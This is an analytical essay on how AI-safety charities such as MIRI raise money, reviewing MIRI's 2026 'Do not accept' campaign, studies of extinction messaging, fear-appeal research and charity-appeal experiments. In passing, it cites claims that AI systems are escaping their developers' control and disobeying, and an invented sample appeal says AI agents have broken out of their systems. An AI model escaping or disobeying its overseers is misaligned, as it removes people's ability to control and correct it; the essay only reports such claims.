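MIRI made its November 2026 campaign with the creative agency Don't Panic. rcc reported that MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. The campaign imitates the terms of service that people accept without reading. Its website, *Do not accept*, lists what AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. According to MIRI's list, the companies' AIs are already escaping control, nobody understands how the systems work, the companies keep breaking their safety promises, "this will very likely kill everyone," and nobody can stop because someone else might build it first.

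Each item comes with sources. As evidence of broken promises, MIRI cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause development it could not make safe, which the company dropped in 2026. The first source for the claim that everyone will very likely die is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published in 2023. More than 700 researchers and public figures have signed it. But the statement only calls for making the risk of extinction "a global priority," and a person can sign that while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

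Visitors can add their name and email address to the refusal and choose to receive updates. The page doesn't ask them for money. Within the five steps, the campaign takes people only as far as subscribing, though MIRI could write to them later to ask for money.

Other campaigners also approach the public as citizens first. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, puts a "Take action" button under its extinction warning. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) starts his list of useful projects with talking to friends and family, posting on social media and contacting elected representatives. He argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Fundraisers face the same problem, since people who agree that something is dangerous usually care more about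 other causes.

rcc objected that the film stirs emotion without attaching it to the right thing. An emotional appeal normally shows people something bad and asks them to do something about it. In this one the emotion is about human extinction, while the request is to stop superintelligence, and nothing in the film connects the two. The film therefore convinces people only that extinction would be bad, which they already thought. rcc added that MIRI never defines superintelligence, even on the website, and that few viewers will visit a site just to hear the argument.

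Caleb Biddulph replied that films like *The Terminator* have already taught people the missing link, and that many of them distrust AI companies anyway. He argued that many people respond better when the emotion comes before the explanation. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, since a cause that never advertises looks like one that few people care about. He added that the Hugging Face attack had been in the news, so most informed people had at least heard that AI can disobey. rcc agreed that emotional appeals are a good idea, but doubted that the average person connects *The Terminator* with the AI they know, which is mostly bad helpdesk chatbots.

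Both sides are guessing about what viewers already know. MIRI could find out fairly cheaply by showing the film to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone what superintelligence has to do with extinction. If Biddulph and Herd are right, the film works as a reminder for people who are already half persuaded. That could still help fundraising, because such people are probably closer to giving than people new to the argument. They would also need to believe that MIRI can do something about the danger, which the film's critics and defenders hardly discussed.

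### Do extinction messages change beliefs?

The largest experiment tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people online for three studies in 2024, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

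The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third study. The rating rose by 0.31 points on that scale, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

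The studies found no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of significance after correction and the third study did not reproduce it. Whichever headlines they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. An organization that warns of extinction therefore probably doesn't take concern away from groups working on bias or jobs, but it has to raise money from people who find those problems more believable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that it doesn't show what happens to funding and political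 agendas.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development. This was the closest they came to measuring an action, but they focus on beliefs in the article and don't report the petition results.

A survey at Harvard came much closer to testing the book's argument. In March 2026, Soares spoke to about 180 people for about 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who responded to the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate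 and six lowered it.

The average hides a large difference between newcomers and everyone else:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The decline among experts comes from two people and may be due to chance. The rest of the pattern matters for fundraising because the main readers of appeals on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum already know the subject well. Another warning would presumably teach them little, and most of the people it could still influence don't receive the appeals.

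The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was also the speaker and the book's co-author. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience was also unusual in its starting average of 50.5%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average answer of 16.2% to a similar question that did not include the condition about unimpeded development.

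Studies with weaker methods have reported larger effects. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% reported being more concerned, and 21% said "much more." But asking people whether a text has just made them more concerned tends to encourage them to say yes. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by comparing groups that had read different things, and found a much smaller shift.

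Expert readers appear harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read articles about AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the increase. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group read "Doomsday" articles, included to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

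### Does extinction beat other messages?

A message that changes minds may still be a poor choice if another would work better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages on six themes to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. In October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each theme: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 questions and so saw every message about three times on average.

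Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The scores only compare the themes with each other, so they don't measure how many people a message would have moved to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations hold for AI.

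The test suggests that extinction is a weak theme for the general public, but people still seem to respond to alarm about things they can picture. For jobs and children, messages that stressed the risk did better than those that relied on consensus or storytelling. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also an alarming subject, did better than those about existential risk.

Averages like these can also mislead fundraisers. Unlike a politician, a charity with a budget of $8 million doesn't need majority support and can be funded by a tiny minority who care intensely. Trippenbach and colleagues write that people already in AI safety were "all moved to action by the early warnings," and suggest that such people are unusual in being able to engage with messages about death. If so, the extinction message could do poorly in every public ranking and still be the right one for finding MIRI's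 donors.

Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, help explain the resistance. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement. Among the answers from those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 8.8% said that AI would stay under human control, and 5% said that it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm. Others thought AI was not a threat yet, and many of them considered other dangers more imminent. Stating a higher probability of extinction won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is decades away, though a credible claim that time is short might.

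Rethink Priorities also polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 on topics including a pause in AI research and the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years. In early 2025 its Pulse survey asked roughly 5,600 people about AI, as part of a project that also tracks attitudes to charitable giving. Both polls recorded existing opinions and did not compare appeals.

### Nobody measured donations

None of these studies measured donations. The main results look like this:

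| Study | Sample | Message | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, US and UK | Five extinction headlines | AI's rated capability to cause catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 at a Harvard event | Talk and debate on the book | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6 points, no control group |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063, US | 18 messages on six themes | Choice of most and least compelling | Existential risk ranked last |
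| Wilson | Small pilot | Three minutes of risk material | Self-reported change in concern | 79% more concerned |

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that later research should use donation and membership records. An experiment with real gifts would need many more people than most of these studies had. Suppose that 1% of recipients respond to a calm letter and 1.5% to an alarmed one, which would be a large improvement. By the usual statistical standards, a charity would have to send each version to about 7,700 people, or more than 15,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference in the amount raised would probably take even more people, because one large gift can outweigh hundreds of small ones. MIRI lists 4,872 contributors over its whole history, too few for such a test, but it could soon run one if "Do Not Accept" signs up tens of thousands of subscribers.

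## How a warning is supposed to lead to a gift

Until a charity runs a test like that, the nearest evidence comes from research on fear appeals, messages that describe a danger so that people will do what the message recommends. Psychologists have run experiments on them since the 1950s, mostly to persuade people to quit smoking, use condoms or drive more carefully, and very little of this research is about money. Psychologists have a detailed theory of when frightened people act, but they have long disagreed about whether it is right.

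### Two judgments

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) and applied it to environmental and technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995). In this model, a person who meets a warning first judges how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). Someone who finds the threat trivial or irrelevant stops there and does nothing. Someone who feels threatened goes on to judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can take it (self-efficacy).

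The size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy, their belief that a remedy will work for them, determines what they do. A sunbather who thinks that she is at risk of skin cancer and that sunscreen prevents it will use sunscreen. Witte calls this danger control. If she thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help, she manages her fear instead by avoiding the subject, telling herself that the risk is exaggerated, or getting angry with the people who are trying to scare her. Witte calls this fear control. A charity therefore needs readers to believe in both the danger and the remedy, and fear can keep them from giving.

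The four possible combinations might look like this in appeals for AI safety. All four texts are invented.

| | High efficacy | Low efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **High threat** | "AI agents have already broken out of their developers' systems. Within three years, one may be beyond anyone's power to stop. A committee is drafting a law on emergency shutdowns and wants our engineer's help. $400 pays for a day of her time." *Reader gives.* | "Superintelligence will kill you and your children. The companies won't stop building it, and nobody knows how to control it. Please give generously." *Reader closes the page, decides it is all hype, or resents the charity.* |
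| **Low threat** | "Chatbots often get bus times wrong. $20 pays someone to check 100 answers and report the mistakes." *Reader does nothing, though the plan would work.* | "AI raises many questions for the decades ahead. Your gift supports our continuing dialogue." *Reader does nothing.* |

Witte's example of a low threat with an effective remedy is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people used them because they did not think radon was a serious danger to them. Witte gives nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology as examples of the opposite case, high threat and low efficacy. Advanced AI would fit there too, because it is unfamiliar and possibly catastrophic, and most people feel unable to influence it.

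After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. If donors are similar, many of those who already fear AI would rather read about the remedy than about the risk. Witte likewise advises concentrating on efficacy with audiences in fear control, because they already feel enough threat.

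People with moderate confidence in a remedy may become more willing to act as the threat grows, but only until the threat outweighs that confidence. Witte calls this the critical point and tried to locate it with a formula:

discriminating value = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score lies above or below the sample's average. A positive result from the formula should mean danger control, and a negative one fear control. In a pilot study of 40 students who read an AIDS prevention message, those with positive results had more favorable attitudes to condoms than those with negative results, but the two groups' intentions to use them did not differ significantly. Because the formula uses standardized scores, zero marks only the average balance of threat and efficacy among the people in the study. A charity could therefore use it to rank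 its readers, but not to find out whether its letter frightens too many of them into giving up.

Very high probabilities of disaster also make an appeal less convincing, because they normally imply that the remedy will probably fail. An estimate such as "we put the chance that AI kills everyone at 95 percent" normally takes account of everything people will do to prevent it, including the charity's own work. A doctor can say that a disease kills nine out of ten untreated patients and that a pill cures it, because the death rate covers only patients who don't take the pill. MIRI's 2025 appeal avoided this problem by using conditional wording, but the 2022 "death with dignity" post left much less room for a remedy.

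### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, is a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 samples in 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in all. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which put the average person who received one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group.

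Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. Because 0.21 is still clearly above zero, the team rejected the idea that fear backfires when a message offers no remedy. It also found no other condition in which fear backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference in either direction.

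Several of the team's other comparisons bear on AI appeals:

- **Severity and susceptibility.** Messages that stressed only severity had an effect of 0.23, and those that stressed both had an effect of 0.39. For behavior alone, the effect of severity was not statistically significant. In an AI appeal, frightening language mainly conveys severity, while a high probability or a short deadline conveys susceptibility.
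- **One-time acts.** Fear worked better for acts that people perform once (0.43) than for those they must repeat (0.21). A single donation is a one-time act, but a monthly one is closer to a habit.
- **Death.** When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16 and those that did not had an effect of 0.34. The margins of error just overlap.

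These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall average. Messages were not randomly assigned to mention death or recommend a one-time act, so the studies being compared may also differ in other ways.

In PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, says that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change" but is no panacea because the effect is still small. Doubling looks too high, since by the team's own formula for converting between odds and standard deviations, an effect of 0.29 raises the odds of change by about 70%. If the full effect applied to a letter with a 1% response rate, the rate would rise to about 1.7%, or 2.2% with an efficacy statement. Most charities would welcome either increase, but both figures are probably too high, because people can improve their attitudes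 and intentions without spending money, unlike donating.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) later examined which kind of efficacy matters in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, which analyzed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, this time leaving out attitudes. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective, but telling people that they were capable of taking it made no difference. This is bad news for a charity, since almost anyone with a bank card can donate and the hard part is showing that the donation helps. Telling people that the action did not work also made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with Witte's model.

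### Why a stricter review disagreed

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, in every combination, and then measured behavior. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behavior only when the threat was high (an effect of 0.71). The researchers concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless pilot studies have shown that the accompanying program raises efficacy.

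One of the three explained their reasoning on the blog Sciencer (2016). Most people will follow a warning not to eat undercooked chicken, because that is easy. A smoker who doubts that he can quit needs another way to keep a good opinion of himself, so he mentions a grandmother who smoked two packs a day for forty years. The writer warns that threatening such people might even make matters worse.

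| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Peters and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies |
| Outcome | Attitudes, intentions and behavior, averaged | Behavior |
| How they identified high efficacy | The message contained an efficacy statement | Experimenters raised efficacy for some participants |
| Effect of threat, high efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Effect of threat otherwise | 0.21 | None |

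The two reviews roughly agree about high-efficacy messages. Much of their disagreement about other messages comes from what each counted as low efficacy. A message without an efficacy statement can still reach people who already trust the remedy. For example, a leaflet might say only that tetanus kills, but most readers already know about the vaccine and trust it. Tannenbaum and colleagues would count this as a message without an efficacy statement, and the leaflet would work, but its success wouldn't show that fear moves people who think nothing can be done.

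*Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation* (Palosaari, Herne and colleagues, 2022) describes two further explanations proposed by Peters and others. One is that frightened people may say they will act because saying so makes them feel better, so a review that counts intentions would exaggerate the effect. This can't be the full explanation, because Tannenbaum and colleagues also analyzed behavior separately and report consistent results. The other is that journals are more likely to publish positive findings, and researchers get those most easily from people who are not yet worried and already believe in the remedy. The published studies would then contain too few people with low efficacy.

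The strict review is limited by having only six studies, and as Palosaari and colleagues point out, strict criteria don't remove publication bias. "High" and "low" efficacy are also relative to each experiment, so the low group in one study may have been more confident than the high group in another. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, went further and concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals at all. The results from 248 samples make that conclusion hard to defend. But their narrower claim, that fear does little for people who see no remedy, remains plausible, and it matters most for AI safety.

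### From a vaccine to a donation

About four-fifths of the samples in *Appealing to Fear* concerned health. The other 43 had almost the same average effect (0.31, compared with 0.28), so the results don't seem to depend on the subject being health. But many of those 43 were about acts such as driving safely, which also protect the person who does them. At least one experiment in the collection tested appeals to help others.

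A vaccine removes most of the risk to the person who gets it, whether or not anyone else does, while a gift to an AI safety organization protects everyone equally, including people who give nothing. Suppose, generously, that MIRI's planned spending of $8 million in 2026 lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. A gift of $100 is one 80,000th of that budget, so it would lower the chance by one in 80 million. By the same reasoning, a person who would pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-a-thousand risk of death should pay about 12 cents to reduce their own risk by that much. But across eight billion people, the same gift would save 100 lives on average.

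If the one-in-a-thousand figure is right, the gift is therefore a very poor way for donors to protect themselves, but a very good way to protect others. A letter that makes readers fear for their own lives, or their children's, encourages them to judge a donation by how much it protects their own families, which makes it look most pointless.

Donors also get no feedback on whether their gifts help. A household that tests for radon can fix the problem and test again to see whether the level fell. Someone who gives to AI safety one year will probably read the next that AI has become more powerful and the danger has grown. If the disaster never comes, nobody will be able to say whether the gift helped. Witte expects people to judge efficacy by experience when a message gives them nothing else to go on. Donors who do this have little reason to become more confident that giving works.

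Climate campaigners face the same difficulty. Palosaari and colleagues, whose own experiment found no significant effect of threat on donations, explain why theory doesn't settle it. Nearly everyone agrees that fear works when efficacy is high and fails when people see no hope at all. The dispute is about people who have a little confidence in the remedy. Witte would expect them to deny the danger or avoid the subject. The rival stage model holds that frightened people look for safety and become biased toward believing in any halfway plausible remedy they are offered. If so, fear might help create the confidence that a donation requires. People also vote and contribute to common causes even when their own share makes almost no difference, so low efficacy does not rule out giving.

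*Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* tested warnings about another shared danger by giving people a more or less threatening article about COVID. The more threatening article did not strengthen their intentions to follow the measures, but it was a weak test of fear because it raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The attempt to raise efficacy is more instructive. It made people more confident that they could follow the measures but no more convinced that the measures worked. AI safety organizations need to change the second kind of belief, by convincing donors that the action they recommend works.

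Witte's two categories also fit less neatly outside health. Witte treats angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as fear control, a reaction against the threat that replaces dealing with it, but for PauseAI, protest is the recommended action. A person might also donate mainly to stop feeling guilty or afraid, then avoid thinking about AI for a year. A health campaign fails when a smoker reacts this way, because the smoker keeps smoking, but the charity still has the donor's money, although it may have trouble getting a second gift.

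### Matches, funding gaps and named hires

Fundraisers can't make $100 a large part of $8 million, but they can give the donor something more tangible to change. They usually do this with matching grants, funding gaps and named costs, each of which affects efficacy in a different way.

A one-for-one match doubles the gift. In the example above, it raises the effect from one in 80 million to one in 40 million, a difference nobody can feel, but most people can grasp that $100 has immediately become $200. If the funder would have paid anyway, however, the donor's gift has released no extra money. If the funder would have given the unclaimed money to a similar group, the gift has mostly moved that money from one organization to another.

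A funding gap suggests that a gift might be decisive. Lightcone expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. If its total was equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 million and $2 million, a $100 gift had a one in 10,000 chance of keeping it open. That chance is small, but the gift could save an entire organization, and the donor would find out within weeks whether it had survived. No single gift toward MIRI's $6 million target would have been decisive in this way, because most of the money was meant for reserves. Warning of closure may also make readers doubt that a charity about to run out of money can do much about superintelligence.

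When an appeal names the cost of a specific item, a donor can pay for all of something small instead of a tiny share of something huge. PauseAI's €175 covers one volunteer's stipend for a month, so a donor who gives that much can fairly claim to have paid the whole month's stipend. Soares did the same on a larger scale with his five funding levels in 2015.

All three methods help donors believe that their money will change something, but like most appeals, they don't explain how that change would make AI safer. In the health experiments, response efficacy meant that the vaccine prevents tetanus. The equivalent here would be that the change makes AI safer. A matched gift toward a researcher's salary is more like a guarantee that the clinic will have a nurse. Donors may well accept one kind of reassurance in place of the other, but the fear appeal experiments do not test this. PauseAI US comes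 closer to explaining how a donation would make AI safer with its argument about milder rules.

The problem is smaller for larger gifts. Someone who can give $8 million can pay for a year of MIRI's work, meet the people who do it and ask what they achieved. If efficacy matters as much as Witte and Peters think, a frightening message should work better on a billionaire than on someone with $100 to spare, which is close to the opposite of the common view that alarming appeals are for the general public.

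## Experiments on frightening and negative charity appeals

Most people in the fear appeal experiments were deciding how to protect themselves. Charity researchers study a decision closer to the one MIRI's readers face, which is whether to give money that will mostly benefit others. Many have compared gloomy appeals with cheerful ones, and some have measured real donations, but hardly any have tried to frighten people.

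### What reliably raises donations

*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies and more than two million participants. On average, a fundraising technique had a correlation of 0.08 with giving, or about 0.16 standard deviations. This is little more than half the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. The effects varied so much between techniques that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The team had low certainty in all of its results because many of the reviews were weak and many of the experiments involved less than $10.

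Some techniques did better than the average. People gave more when they saw others give (a correlation of 0.22), when others could see them give (0.15), and when an appeal presented one victim instead of many (0.13). Each dollar of tax relief brought in about $1.44 in extra gifts, an estimate based mostly on American data. The team also recommends telling donors what their gift will achieve.

AI safety organizations already do several of these things. MIRI publishes the names of larger donors, Palisade shows donors' comments on its donation page, and year-end fundraising depends partly on the American tax deduction. Presenting a single victim is harder, because extinction would kill eight billion people and has not happened yet. In the studies that Saeri and colleagues reviewed, larger groups of victims made people feel that a gift would achieve less (−0.21). Other researchers have since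 failed to reproduce a classic experiment on single victims, so the advantage of presenting a single victim may be smaller than the reviews suggest.

Severe and certain disasters were a partial exception. For problems such as famine, the number of victims mattered less, and gifts were larger than for minor problems such as a shortage of schoolbooks. This finding may not apply to charities that warn of catastrophe, because a famine differs from a schoolbook shortage in many ways besides severity, including how much television coverage it gets. Nobody randomly assigned donors to hear a mild or a terrible account of the same problem. Donors to famine relief also know that people are hungry now, while many of the people MIRI would like to reach doubt that AI will ever kill anyone.

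This large body of evidence includes almost nothing on negative emotion. Saeri and colleagues note that charities commonly use emotional appeals but that the reviews seldom examined them directly. The closest was a meta-analysis by Xu and Huang (2020) of gain and loss framing, which means describing the same facts as something to win or something to lose.

### Gains, losses and whether a gift helps

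Xu and Huang pooled 25 studies with 5,811 participants to compare gain-framed appeals, which might ask donors to save a child, with loss-framed ones, which might warn that a child will go to bed hungry. They found no difference in whether people gave (correlation −0.006), and age, gender, student status and study setting did not change the result. The margin of error runs from −0.10 to 0.09. For a letter with a 1% response rate, loss framing could therefore raise the rate to about 1.4% or cut it to about 0.7%, and either change would matter to a fundraiser.

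Even if loss and gain frames had exactly the same effect, that would reveal little about alarm. Suppose one letter reads "Without a treaty, AI may kill eight billion people" and another reads "With a treaty, eight billion people can survive AI." The first is a loss frame and the second a gain frame, but anyone who believes either letter learns of the same terrible danger. To test alarm, a charity would have to change how probable, frightening or close the danger sounds.

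*Improving the Effectiveness of Fundraising Messages* (Das, Kerkhof and Kuiper, 2008) examined framing together with two other features of an appeal. The researchers stopped 160 people near a university campus and gave each one of eight messages for the Dutch Leprosy Foundation. The messages presented either statistics or the story of a patient called Jit, and stressed either the harm of not giving or the good of giving. Half of the messages also explained that the foundation could reach its goal, saying that 165,000 supporters had made it possible to find and treat 150,000 patients a year and that €50 would detect, treat and rehabilitate one patient.

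Only the explanation about reaching the goal made people more likely to say they would donate. Statistics made the charity's work seem more relevant when the frame was negative rather than positive (2.89 against 2.67 on a five-point scale), while Jit's story did so when the frame was positive rather than negative (2.96 against 2.68). MIRI's 2025 appeal fits the first pattern because it combines an abstract claim about everyone on Earth with a terrible outcome. But in this experiment, making the charity seem more relevant did not make people more likely to say they would donate.

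The study was small, with about 20 people per message, and the effect on intentions only just reached statistical significance. It asked people about giving later in the year but did not measure donations. Das and colleagues give the example of people who agree that a war is horrendous but keep their money because they suspect that a corrupt government will stop the aid from getting through. The example applies well to AI safety, where a reader may agree that the danger is serious but not give because they think no small nonprofit can stop the AI companies.

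### Appeals that people dislike and still answer

Studies that measured actual donations were more favorable to negative appeals. *Positive appeals are liked, but negative appeals work better* (Erlandsson and Nilsson, 2015) reports two studies in which people read either a positive or a negative charity advertisement and could then donate money. Readers liked the positive advertisement more, and it made them happier and more hopeful, but the negative one raised more money in both studies.

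The same proportion of people gave something after each advertisement, but those who had read the negative one were more likely to give everything they could. This result is hard to apply to a fundraising campaign, because participants in such studies have only a small, fixed sum to give, while people who receive a fundraising letter do not give away all their money. The fixed sum may also have hidden part of the effect, since people who gave all of it could not give more.

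Evaluating these appeals requires counting both donors and dollars. Saeri and colleagues describe how telling people that even a penny will help brings in more donors but shrinks the average gift so much that the total hardly changes. A charity that tracked only its response rate would conclude that the penny message worked and the negative advertisement did not.

*Attitudes and donation behavior toward positive and negative charity appeals* (Erlandsson, Nilsson and Västfjäll, 2018) extended the work to four studies. Negative appeals raised more in two of them and at least as much in the other two, though readers again preferred the positive appeals and thought better of the organizations behind them. How much people liked an appeal poorly predicted how much they gave, but in a further study people expected the appeals they liked to raise more money.

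People are therefore unreliable judges of which appeal will make them give. This weakens the evidence from message tests in which respondents rank what they find compelling, including the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, where respondents ranked existential risk last. For the same reason, a charity can learn little about an alarming letter's effect on income from complaints about it. Extinction messages may still fail to raise money, since a message can be both disliked and ineffective.

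### Guilt on public television

The largest set of appeals comes from *An Empathy-Helping Perspective on Consumers' Responses to Fund-Raising Appeals* (Fisher, Vandenbosch and Antia, 2008), a study of four real fundraising drives by a public television station over two years. American public television is free to watch, and presenters interrupt programs for pledge breaks, when they ask viewers for money. The researchers sorted 4,868 appeals from 584 breaks by whether the viewer or somebody else would benefit and by whether the emotion was positive or negative, then compared the appeals with the number of telephone calls to the station.

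Appeals did best when they described benefits to others and evoked negative emotions. Appeals about what viewers would get for themselves, especially cheerful ones, reduced the number of calls. According to *Powerful donor motivators for fundraising* (2008), a press release about the study, viewers gave because they felt obliged to. People who care about an organization expect to think badly of themselves, or to have others think badly of them, if they don't help it. Live Science's *The Key to Fundraising* called the technique a guilt trip.

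The station's staff chose the scripts, so this was not an experiment. They may have saved the most desperate pleas for the last night of a drive or the break after a popular program, when more viewers would have called anyway. Each break averaged about eight appeals, so the researchers could not tie a call to a particular sentence. They also counted calls rather than dollars. Still, the study covered a great many viewers deciding at home whether to call.

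A gift does little to protect its donor, and the finding about benefits to others gives AI safety organizations a second reason not to dwell on the donor's own survival. MIRI's phrase "everyone, everywhere on Earth" includes the reader but emphasizes everyone else. A letter that opened with the reader's own death would be closer to the appeals that reduced calls, although a warning of death differs from a promise of good television.

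Among AI safety organizations, Lightcone most resembles the television station, because it runs LessWrong, a forum that thousands of people read without paying. Someone who has read it for years could easily feel that it is their turn to contribute. Most of the other organizations have given the public little that people would feel guilty about not paying for.

### Threats from Congress

AI safety, unlike leprosy and public television, involves a fight over what governments should do. Campaign groups raising money in such fights often warn supporters about their opponents. Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, tested such warnings with NARAL Ohio, which campaigned for legal abortion. They sent 9,000 letters to women in one Ohio county who were registered Democrats but not members of the group, and randomly assigned each woman one of three versions.

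All three versions described the group's goals and past victories and asked for a contribution. The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were working to ban certain abortions, and that if they succeeded, "women will lose many of the rights they currently have." The opportunity letter added that powerful members of Congress were working to remove restrictions, and used almost the same words to say that women would gain new rights if they succeeded. Every envelope also contained a postcard to President Clinton that the women could sign and return for the group to deliver.

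| Letter | Delivered | Gifts | Gifts per 1,000 | Postcards | Postcards per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,589 | 6 | 2.3 | 28 | 10.8 |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 | 4.3 | 23 | 9.1 |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 | 3.9 | 39 | 15.2 |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not. The table gives that conclusion very little support. The threat and opportunity letters differed by a single gift, and even the gap between threat and control could easily be luck. If each of the 17 gifts in the threat and control groups had been equally likely to come from either letter, the threat letter would have received 11 or more about one time in six. The researchers called the result marginally significant using a lenient standard, a one-tailed test at the 10% level. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size by the usual standard, they would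 have needed about 12,600 delivered letters of each kind, five times as many as they had.

The control letter was also alarming. It began with the claim that safe abortions were harder to get than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that legalized abortion nationwide. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a specific threat to an already alarming letter. Most AI safety organizations also face the choice of whether to add one.

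Postcards showed the opposite pattern, by a wider margin. Women who read about an opportunity returned 39, while those who read about a threat returned 23. Miller and Krosnick suggest that people choose whichever action suits the situation. To stop a hostile bill, they might pay for professional lobbyists, since Congress can override a president's veto. To support a friendly bill, they might send a card to a president who already agrees with it. If this is right, an alarming letter about AI companies would be better at raising money for MIRI's policy staff than at getting people to phone Congress for PauseAI US. But this explanation rests on a few dozen postcards and even fewer gifts.

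In four later field experiments on political action, Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson found scant evidence that negative messages move people to act more than positive ones do. Their negative messages combined bad news, warnings about what people would lose under a policy, and arguments for keeping things as they were, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of the three. In LSE's *New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action any more than positive messaging* (2019), they suggest that the results were weak because political action requires people to give something up but mostly benefits others. The same is true of a gift to AI safety.

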